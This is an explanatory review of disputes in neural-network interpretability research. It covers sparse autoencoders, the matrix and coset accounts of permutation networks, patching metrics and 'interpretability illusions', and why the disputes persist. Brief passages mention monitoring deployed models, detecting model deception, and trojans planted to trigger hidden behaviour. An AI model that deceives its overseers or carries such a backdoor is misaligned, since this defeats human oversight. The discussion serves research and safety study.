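Even these defenders don't recommend SAEs for controlling models in everyday use. They call this "controlled damage", because it pushes a model's activations away from their normal values. They think it is useful in research, where turning an item up is a good way to check its label. If turning up the "baseball" item makes a model talk about baseball, the label describes something the item does and is less likely to be an accident of the texts researchers used to find it.

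### Are the items the model's own features?

An SAE could do poorly in all these comparisons and still identify a model's features correctly, so other researchers have examined the dictionaries themselves. If a network has a definite set of features and SAEs find them, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization and found that they learned different features.

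This could mean that each SAE finds a different part of one large set of real features, in which case its list is merely incomplete. It could also mean that activations can be divided up in many ways and that chance decides which one an SAE learns, which would make it doubtful that there are definite features to find. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the study as a warning that a dictionary may be incomplete. Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs are highly sensitive to their starting point. Both summaries are fair, but only the second casts doubt on what an SAE does find.

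In another 2025 study, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random parameters and found that the items could still be interpreted. These untrained models had not learned any concepts, so the apparent meaning probably comes from regularities in the text, which remain even after the text passes through a random network. An item with a clear label is therefore weak evidence that a trained model has learned the concept.

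Researchers usually compare SAEs using a set of tests called SAEBench. One test measures how well a single item can identify a topic, a language or a sentiment. Another measures whether changing items can edit one fact without affecting related facts, for example by changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French. Researchers have treated good scores as a sign that an SAE has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by handicapping SAEs. In one version, they fixed the directions at random, so the SAE could learn only when to use each one.

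On the single-item test, an SAE with frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. This test cannot show that an SAE has learned the right directions, because among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will match almost any topic by luck. On the editing test, the frozen version scored between 0.57 and 0.62 and the trained one between 0.72 and 0.74. The difference was largest in reconstruction, where another type of SAE captured 85% of the variation in the activations when fully trained and 58% with frozen directions.

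The study's headline result, that random baselines match trained SAEs, depends mostly on a milder restriction. It let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). SAEs trained this way captured 79% of the variation. Their items were nearly as easy to describe as a fully trained SAE's (0.88 against 0.90), and at one setting they scored 0.78 on editing, slightly above the fully trained version.

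The milder rule leaves more room for learning than it seems to. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions among 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These nearly frozen SAEs could therefore learn quite a lot about real features, so their success is weak evidence of what a random dictionary can do. The fully frozen versions are the better baseline, and trained SAEs clearly beat them on two of the three tests above. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

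Their other experiment used artificial activations, so they knew which features an SAE should find. They made up 3,200 features and combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 activations. When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A closely related design, which applies the limit to a whole batch of examples, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but captured 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%. All four captured 71% of the variation, so measuring reconstruction alone would not have shown that the top-k SAE recovered more features.

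SAEs can therefore find the true features under favourable conditions, but they can also miss nearly all of them without the usual scores revealing the failure. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real language model. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, and Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

### Does the distinction between discovery and action explain the results?

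Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good results with the bad ones. In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers named a concept beforehand and a method had to detect or produce it. The team would expect SAEs to lose such tests. An SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the original activations, so a classifier that uses the originals has an advantage. Prompting is hard to beat because companies train models to follow instructions. Peng's team argues that SAEs are more useful when researchers are trying to find out what the concept is. The concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as nobody knew in advance that it was the answer.

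One of their two main examples is a method for finding out why some news headlines attract more readers. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. They picked the SAE features that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. These descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than of those from rival methods, such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

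In the other example, Anthropic researchers studied a model as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by changing the activations.

In both cases, researchers could check the answer without trusting the SAE. Once someone suggests that protests attract readers, anyone can mark which headlines are about protests and count the clicks. The count would be right even if the SAE item had missed half of those headlines, whereas a monitor that relied on the item would miss half of what it was meant to detect. SAEs can therefore be useful for discovery even if many of their items are not features of the network, since researchers can discard bad suggestions and need only enough good ones.

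The distinction fits most but not all of the evidence. Wu and colleagues cite the Sieve project's work on regular expressions as a success for SAEs, but the concept in that work was known beforehand, as were the forum tags in the later steering experiment. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results with known concepts are improving and say they don't mean to rule out such uses.

Some problems fall between the two categories. Suppose a classifier has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and nobody has examples that separate gender from profession. Researchers know which concept they want to remove but can't train a probe for it. With an SAE, they can read the feature labels and switch off the features related to gender. One group did this successfully, but a simple method that deleted gendered words later worked well too. This kind of case may be the most interesting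 for safety, because it can be hard to collect clean examples of a model deceiving people. It is still unknown whether SAEs have a real advantage in such cases.

The two examples of discovery also support only part of what researchers originally hoped SAEs would do. The headline study used an SAE to learn about headlines and did not test whether the SAE's items matter to a language model's own computation. It is also partly the defenders' own work, since Rajiv Movva is a lead author of both that study and the paper defending SAEs. The couplet study did look inside a model, but with a related tool called a transcoder, which uses a sparse dictionary to predict a component's output from its input. Peng and colleagues group the two tools together, as they note in a footnote.

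Their proposal therefore reconciles the results mainly by narrowing the claim. In 2024, many people hoped for a full list of a model's features that they could read and control. The narrower claim is that SAEs are good at suggesting things to check. That is useful and better supported than the larger claim ever was, but people who wanted the full list have still lost most of what they hoped for. Peng and colleagues also concede that a reader who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts has no reason to put more effort into SAEs.

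A fairer test of the narrower claim would be to give one team an SAE and another only a model's written output, and see which finds more hidden problems. Barez and colleagues report a similar comparison for other tools that read activations, in which AI agents with the tools were no better at predicting a model's behaviour than agents with only transcripts. SAEs might do better, but their defenders can't assume that they would.

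### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The narrower view has become common advice. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploring what features exist, and probes or other supervised methods for studying a concept researchers have already chosen. They also suggest small SAE dictionaries for monitoring models in use, because these need little compute. They prefer transcoders for explaining how one part of a network transforms its input.

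Researchers at the large laboratories also still use sparse dictionaries. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team that gave SAEs a lower priority, helped write a toolkit in December 2025 that uses them to analyse collections of text. It can, for example, find differences between the outputs of two versions of a model. This is the kind of discovery that Peng's team recommends, and it fits the DeepMind team's turn towards practical problems.

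The table below separates the points on which most researchers now agree from those that are still open.

| Question | State of the dispute in 2026 | Evidence that moved opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Are SAEs the best way to detect a concept that researchers can name? | Mostly agreed that they are not | The 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues; DeepMind's harmful-intent test |
| Are they the best way to steer a model? | Agreed that prompting is better; disputed how close SAEs can come to fine-tuning | Wu and colleagues, then Jørgensen and Hansen in the SAEs' favour |
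| Do clear labels and good benchmark scores prove that an SAE has found real features? | Increasingly accepted that they do not | SAEs trained on random networks; the frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues |
| Does a network have one true set of features for an SAE to find? | Disputed | The study of random starting points raised doubts; no experiment has settled it |
| Are SAEs useful for discovering unknown concepts? | Widely accepted; disputed whether they beat reading a model's output | The headline and couplet studies |

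## How can two sound studies explain the same network differently?

Two sound studies can explain the same network differently when the evidence each collects fits both explanations. The clearest example comes from networks trained to combine permutations, which are much simpler than language models. Researchers can run these networks on every possible input, and mathematicians have a complete theory of the task, whereas in the dispute over sparse autoencoders nobody knew which features the model really had. Two teams still published different accounts of the algorithm these networks had learned. A third team later found that each had described part of the same structure.

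### Permutations, groups and cosets

Three objects can stand in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Each order stands for a permutation, the rearrangement that turns ABC into it. BAC stands for swapping the first two places, and ACB for swapping the last two. Doing one permutation after another always gives one of these six. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Swapping the last two places first gives ACB and then CAB, so the result depends on which swap comes first.

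The six permutations form a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining, or "multiplying", any two members. One member must change nothing (here ABC), every member must have a member that undoes it, and (ab)c must equal a(bc) for any members a, b and c.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Doing nothing and swapping the last two places form a subgroup, since no combination of them changes the first letter. A coset contains every result of applying a given permutation and then one member of the subgroup. Starting from BAC, this gives BAC and BCA, the two orders that begin with B. The six orders divide this way into three cosets, one for each first letter. Applying the subgroup's members before the other permutation instead groups the orders by where A ends up, so BAC and CAB belong together because both have A in second place.

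In the experiments, a small network receives two permutations and has to output their product. The main experiments used permutations of five objects, of which there are 120, giving 14,400 possible input pairs.

### Matrices or cosets?

According to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, the networks solve the task by turning permutations into matrices. Mathematicians call such a translation a representation, written ρ, if multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

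1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. Give every possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. With three objects and the simplest matrices of zeros and ones, it counts the objects that stay in place when c is undone and the correct permutation applied. If the answer is BCA, then BCA scores 3, each of BAC, ACB and CBA scores 1, and the other two score 0. (The networks use "irreducible" representations, the smallest building blocks of the others. Here, the relevant one lowers every score by 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

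Chughtai's team examined one network in detail and found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores it gave to possible answers. In most of its hidden neurons, the product matrix accounted for only about 11% of the variation, but deleting that part raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Deleting the rest made no difference. The team found similar patterns in networks trained on seven different groups, though the particular representations varied with the random starting point.

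In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. Each hidden neuron adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second, then applies ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The team noticed that the numbers being added took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

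A simplified neuron for three objects shows why this is useful. Suppose it checks whether the product begins with B. The first permutation contributes 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it puts B in first, second or third place. The second contributes −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether it fills the first place from the first, second or third. The sum is zero exactly when the second permutation moves B into first place. Otherwise, either this neuron or a partner with the signs reversed becomes active, and the network gives more support to the answers that don't begin with B, so that enough checks of this kind leave only one answer.

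Stander's team measured how well a neuron fits this pattern by dividing the variation within cosets by the total variation. They trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. For over 99.2% of the neurons, some subgroup gave a ratio below 1, and the ratio was usually less than a millionth. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

They also altered the networks to test their predictions. They expected that reversing the sign of one permutation's numbers would stop the sums from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. They expected reversing both signs to do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both positive and negative sums, reduced the loss.

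Both teams had experiments in which the network behaved as they expected, partly because the two algorithms can produce the same scores. In the three-object example, the matrix score for a possible answer equals the number of places where its letter matches the correct answer's, and each match means that the two orders share a coset. Stander's team proved a more general link between shared cosets and the matrix scores. The agreement between the network's scores and the matrix algorithm's was therefore not evidence against cosets.

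The teams disagreed about what happened inside the network. Stander's team could not find the tables of matrices that Chughtai's team had reported, or any sign of matrix multiplication, except for a simple representation that uses only 1 and −1. They write that understanding the divergence "required extensive effort". There was little hostility that could explain the disagreement. Stander's team discussed the project with Chughtai and thank Nanda for telling them not to worry about offending him.

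Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the case to argue for a new reviewing platform, and call the two results "incomparable" because of their experimental methods. The task and the network design were the same, though, and the teams differed in what they measured. Chughtai's team measured how much of a neuron's activity they could build from the entries of representation matrices, while Stander's measured how constant that activity was within cosets. A neuron can score well on both measures, so neither team's main measurement could rule out the other's account.

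### How the third study tested its account

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024; not the AxBench team) explains how one neuron can have both properties. With three objects, the irreducible 2×2 matrices rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle, and each of the six permutations moves its corners differently. A neuron's number for a permutation is the position, along a fixed line, of one corner after the move. This position depends on the entries of the matrix, as Chughtai's team found. It can take at most three values because the corner can land in only three places, and the permutations that move it to the same place form a coset, as Stander's team found. The values 1, 0 and −1 in the earlier example are the heights of the corners of a tilted triangle.

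For five objects, the most commonly learned representation of this kind moves five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron input with both of the earlier properties must have this form. For a single input to a single neuron, their account therefore only combines the other two. It also describes how the neurons work together, with at least one neuron for every pair of points and the same line for all of them.

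The unified account also solved a puzzle from the first study, where Chughtai's team had seen networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. By this account, the more common one needs a set of 5 points and at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and at least 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the fewer points one needs, the more often networks learn it.

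The main test turned each explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program uses the explanation to build an idealized version of the network and calculates how far the correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 points and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program can't guarantee that the real network is right on that input. The proportion of inputs that pass is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

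The simplest way to check accuracy is to try all 14,400 pairs, which took 2.20 seconds on average. The program based on the unified account took 0.75 seconds, because a good explanation makes much of the checking unnecessary. Across 100 networks, this program guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. On inspection, 55 of the networks fitted the unified account, and their average guarantee was 91.7%. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

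That comparison is less decisive than it looks. Wu's team wrote the coset program themselves and admit that its assumptions may be unnecessarily pessimistic. They did not build a program for the matrix account, which in their view leaves the crucial multiplication step unexplained. They also say that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. A high guarantee is much more informative, because the program can't produce one unless the network is that accurate.

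Their control for Stander's interventions may be the more useful result for other researchers. They repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except zero alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The results still followed the same pattern: reversing one sign reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 99.69%, and using the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Passing the interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have shown it was wrong.

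A more recent paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the unified account. It proves that each neuron in a similar network trained on every pair almost certainly converges to a single irreducible representation. The matrices describing the neuron's weights also take the simple form that Wu's team observed. However, these neurons square their input instead of using ReLU, and the theorem does not establish that their values are constant on cosets.

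The two studies are only partly reconciled. All 100 networks had both properties that the first two teams reported, but Wu's team claims to understand only about half of the networks.

### Several explanations can fit equally well

The two accounts of the group networks could be combined, but some explanations that fit the same behaviour are incompatible. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, so that only one explanation of a given behaviour meets a fixed set of standards for a good explanation.

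One study trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two inputs and one output, the network has only 18 connections, so there are at most 262,144 ways to keep some and remove the rest. A computer can check them all, but a language model has far too many connections for such a search.

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. When Méloux and colleagues did this, they found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and many valid interpretations of each one. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux's team tried this with only two algorithms, and the network matched both perfectly, each in several places.

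Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation is the number that are true: 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts both 1 and 2 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who counts only 2 as "on" will conclude that it computes AND. Either reading can form part of an explanation of XOR. More observations of the neuron won't resolve the disagreement, because both researchers already know its value for every input.

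Two teams could therefore publish incompatible explanations of a network without either making a mistake. Méloux and colleagues point out that this need not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters more to someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer, and that person needs stricter standards or several kinds of evidence. The study shows that a perfect score under the usual standards doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one, but it doesn't show how many explanations would fit a language model.

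### The choice of metric can change which component matters

Researchers can also reach different conclusions because they make different choices when using the same method. In one common form of activation patching, they run a model on a corrupted prompt and replace the activation of one component with its value from the original prompt. As Lan and colleagues define it, the component's score is

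Δ(k) = F(Mₖ(x′)) − F(M(x′))

where x′ is the corrupted prompt, M is the model, Mₖ is the model with component k patched, and F is the metric that the researcher has chosen. A high score suggests that the component contributes to the behaviour.

Suppose the original prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted one replaces "Eiffel" with an invented name. The model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The table uses invented numbers and assumes only three words are possible.

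| Run on the corrupted prompt | Paris logit | Rome logit | London logit | Paris logit minus Rome logit | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 6% |
| Component A patched | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| Component B patched | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 11% |

If F is the difference between the Paris and Rome logits, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so B seems more important. If F is the probability of Paris, A scores 27 percentage points and B only 5, so the ranking is reversed. Both calculations are correct. Patching A raises the logit for Paris, while patching B lowers the logit for Rome and leaves London as the most probable answer. A team looking for the component that recalls Paris should prefer A, and one studying how the model suppresses Rome should prefer B.

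Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of corrupted prompt can also cause problems. An unnatural prompt may produce activations that the model never has in normal use, and a component may then score highly for reasons unrelated to its usual function. Researchers also have to remove components one at a time and see whether the circuit performs worse, because high scores don't show that it needs all of them. Two papers that make these choices differently may disagree about a circuit even if both report their results correctly.

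### A test can be too easy to pass

Causal abstraction is a stricter way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by first calculating S, the sum of the first two. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the answer is 6. A researcher replaces S with 9, its value for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, so the algorithm's answer becomes 12. She then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activations she thinks store S with those from its run on 4, 5 and 6. The network passes the test if it also outputs 12. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests it passes.

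To make the replacement, she needs a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this rule can be as complicated as the researcher likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm by some rule. In one experiment, they achieved 100% accuracy with language models that had random parameters and could not do the task, so the accuracy came from the translation rule rather than the model.

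Most researchers avoid this extreme by allowing only linear rules, which treat variables as directions in activation space. The restriction makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that networks store information this way. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated form, a linear rule may miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a rule should be. Researchers who disagree about that can run the same test on the same network and accept different algorithms.

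Even simple rules can be too permissive. Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for two algorithms in one tiny network. It helps to repeat a test in a case where the explanation must be false, as Wu's team did with the 53-hour clock. If the explanation still passes, its original success is little evidence that it is correct.

### What is an "interpretability illusion"?

In a related dispute, both sides agree that an intervention changes a model's output but disagree about what this shows. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied a kind of activation patching that changes an activation only along one chosen direction. They showed that the output can change as expected even when the model does not use this direction to store the relevant information. They called the mistake of concluding that it does an "interpretability illusion".

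Two sound studies can differ in how they explain even a network with three hidden neurons. Suppose that for an input x the neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and that the output is twice the second value plus the third. The network therefore returns x. This output comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. A researcher patches from the second run into the first along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally. Their sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction carried the input. But the patch worked by activating the second neuron, which is normally 0, and it left the third neuron unchanged.

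Makelov and his co-authors found similar effects in GPT-2 Small when it chose a name to complete a sentence, and in the larger GPT-2 XL when it recalled facts. They argued that researchers should expect such effects in practice, especially when they search automatically for directions that change the output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the illusions found in real models were artefacts of how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its searches. They also argued that the technical definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations met it, but they credited the original paper with moving the field forward.

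The first objection is about facts, so other researchers could test it. They could repeat the searches with more varied training examples, try the resulting directions on new prompts, and check whether the directions still work by activating normally inactive parts of the model. If the effect disappeared, the reply would be right about its cause. If it persisted across many tasks and search procedures, Makelov's warning would apply widely.

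The second objection is partly about the word "illusion". Makelov's team was concerned with cases in which a patch succeeds only because it includes something that later parts of the network ignore, such as the first neuron in the three-neuron example. Patching the second neuron alone changes nothing, because its value is zero in both runs. The reply did not consider this kind of dependence enough to make an explanation illusory. More experiments could show how often this dependence occurs, but not whether "illusion" is a good name for it.

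In the three-neuron network, changing the chosen direction can control the output, but the network does not normally use this direction to carry its input. That control may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but explaining the model's ordinary behaviour requires knowing which directions it normally uses. If researchers say whether they are claiming that a direction can control the output or that the model normally uses it, they can compare their results without first agreeing on what to call an illusion.

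## Why do these disagreements go unresolved for years?

Good studies can conflict for technical reasons, but those reasons don't explain why so few people try to reconcile them. Researchers seem to earn more credit for new methods than for checking old ones. Many papers are too vague to refute, separate communities use different words for the same idea, nobody can read everything, and companies keep some of the evidence private. Researchers may also be wrong about what their colleagues believe. Researchers have measured how large fields behave and how much companies disclose, but not how much a field's size or a company's secrecy prolongs a dispute. The evidence for the other causes is mostly examples and researchers' accounts of their own field.

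### Settling a dispute earns little credit

In 2024, a researcher found a flaw in the evidence for a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Its inventors had compared it with a widely used optimizer that they had not tuned properly. The researcher explained the problem on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, and said publicly that the field wouldn't value one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report this case in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. In their experience, reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism, and a few have ties to its authors.

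The largest conferences also generally have no editors who can remove a flawed paper or attach a correction, so an error can survive its own discovery. In 2020, OpenAI researchers studied a method called best-of-n, in which a language model writes n replies and a second model picks the one it scores highest. They wanted to know how far this selection moves the output from what the model would normally write. They gave the distance, a quantity called the KL divergence, as exactly

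log n − (n − 1)/n

Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only an upper limit on the distance, and a loose one. If a model always writes the same reply, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the distance is 0, but the formula gives about 0.64. Several later studies relied on the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether the results of those studies change.

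Refutations sometimes win recognition, but they can come years after the original claims. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications in deep reinforcement learning, where networks learn by trial and error, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. Their paper won an award, but some of the publications were six years old by then, and other researchers had already built on them.

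Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. Several of them have also written refutations, so they would benefit if the field rewarded such work more. One of the few numbers they give is that a critique of a famous 2019 paper has 2% as many citations as the paper. That is weak evidence of unfair treatment, since people cite a famous paper for many reasons unrelated to the criticism. A better test would compare the later careers of people who wrote refutations with those of people who wrote equally careful papers on new methods.

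Olah and Carter blamed the neglect of explanation more on a lack of support than on bad motives. The optimizer case fits their view, because the researcher had done the checking and was happy to share it, but saw no way to publish it that would count as a contribution.

### Vague papers are hard to refute

When Google researchers introduced batch normalization, a technique that makes networks easier to train, they said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". By this they meant changes in the distribution of a network's activations during training. They never said how to measure the change, so nobody could tell exactly what would prove them wrong. Later papers repeated the explanation as fact, although some research suggests it is mistaken.

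Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use this case to show how researchers present speculation as explanation. They also complain that papers often fail to identify what caused an improvement. For example, one team found that a series of gains in language modelling came from better tuning rather than the new network designs that researchers had originally credited. A design that had hardly changed since 1997 outperformed all the newer ones when it was tuned as carefully.

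Their third complaint is about mathematics that impresses readers without helping them. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising him to add equations to a paper because reviewers like them. The paper that introduced Adam, a very popular optimizer, included a theorem about simpler problems than the paper's main subject, and the proof later turned out to be wrong.

Misused language is the complaint that bears most directly on disputes. "Reading comprehension" came to mean scoring well on particular datasets, and a reader could answer 73% of the questions in one of them from a single sentence. Researchers also have no agreed definition of "interpretability", so two papers that seem to disagree about it may be about different things.

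In the worst case, a claim is too vague to dispute. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, made this objection in 2020 to InstaHide, a privacy method. Its inventors called it private "without ever saying what that means", and he pointed out that nobody could break a privacy guarantee that the inventors had never defined.

Lipton and Steinhardt only suspected that these habits were spreading. They offered some explanations, labelled as speculation: complacency after so much success, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and attention from journalists and investors. They also took seriously the objection that a fast, messy field may learn more than a slow, careful one. For example, the 2012 paper that made deep learning famous combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some proved unnecessary. Those tests would have taken substantial resources, and they might not have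 been worth the delay.

The habits have survived. The poorly tuned comparison in 2024 repeats a mistake that Lipton and Steinhardt described in 2018. In 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues found that when one attack on AI systems appears better than another, the reason is often that researchers measured success differently. These examples are hand-picked, as the 2018 ones were, so they can't show whether the habits have become more common. Someone could find out by drawing random papers from 2018 and 2026, hiding the dates and asking experienced readers to score them for these habits.

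### Different communities use different words

Even the word "mechanistic" has several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

| Sense | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic |
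| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI, especially language models |

A probing study that shows only a correlation is mechanistic in the second sense but not the first, and whether it is mechanistic in the third sense depends on who wrote it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to two groups of researchers who worked on the same models but rarely talked to each other. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying the internals of language models by 2016, and held their first large workshop on the subject in 2018. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image models, to distinguish his approach from the usual one of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer. His approach was new in that field, but when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, others there already had similar aims and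 methods.

Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. When the two groups met at academic conferences, the older group complained that the newcomers ignored its work. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

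In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made a similar complaint about others in his field. His main example was superposition. Machine-learning researchers outside the field had studied much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and he thought the new vocabulary had isolated the two groups from each other. He acknowledged that the safety researchers knew of the older work and had discussed it much more thoroughly by 2022.

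One of Casper's readers supplied another example of apparent duplication, while another thought that reinventing and reframing ideas was valuable in itself. A third disputed his claim that detecting deception is almost the same problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. A trojan makes the model behave very differently when given a certain cue. Deception depends more on the reasoning behind an answer, and the answer itself may look normal. This kind of objection can be tested by checking whether methods for finding trojans also find deception. If they do, the separate name adds little, but if they fail, the two problems differ in a way that matters.

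The split probably slowed the field somewhat. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that badly designed probing experiments could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Anyone who knew this had a good reason to try sparse autoencoders on random networks well before the 2025 study that did so. Nobody can say how much sooner the dispute over sparse autoencoders would have progressed if more people had known the older result.

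The communities have since grown closer. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers adopting the newer label, "mechanistic interpretability", partly because students and funders like it. Barez and colleagues include work from as early as 1986 in the field's history and say that once-scattered groups are converging on the name. However, *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that academics have not widely adopted the name. Both accounts could be right, since academics can take part in the discussion without agreeing on what "mechanistic" means.

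### Nobody can read everything

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, who cite a news site for the number. They say submissions have grown tenfold in less than ten years. Reading every abstract at one a minute would take more than 450 hours.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines what happens to new ideas in fields that produce many papers. It uses 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to compare years with few new papers to years with many. The table gives the estimates.

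| Papers in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| New papers that reach the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

A paper counts as disruptive if more later papers cite it alone than cite it together with the work it builds on. Chu and Evans also compared the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000, where 1 means that the order stayed the same. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it produced 100,000.

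Readers and reviewers with too many papers to read may judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. New ideas may also appear so quickly that they compete for attention and none has time to spread through the field.

If this is right, famous results are harder to correct in large fields. A 2014 paper on the Doc2Vec method has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that readers could learn this only by piecing together comments from around the internet, until two researchers compiled them in 2023.

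The study doesn't prove that size causes stagnation. Fields tend to grow as they age, and an older field may have a stable set of famous papers because it has found good ones. Chu and Evans still found an effect of size after allowing for time, but they acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule out this explanation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of what researchers believe, because critics cite the papers they attack.

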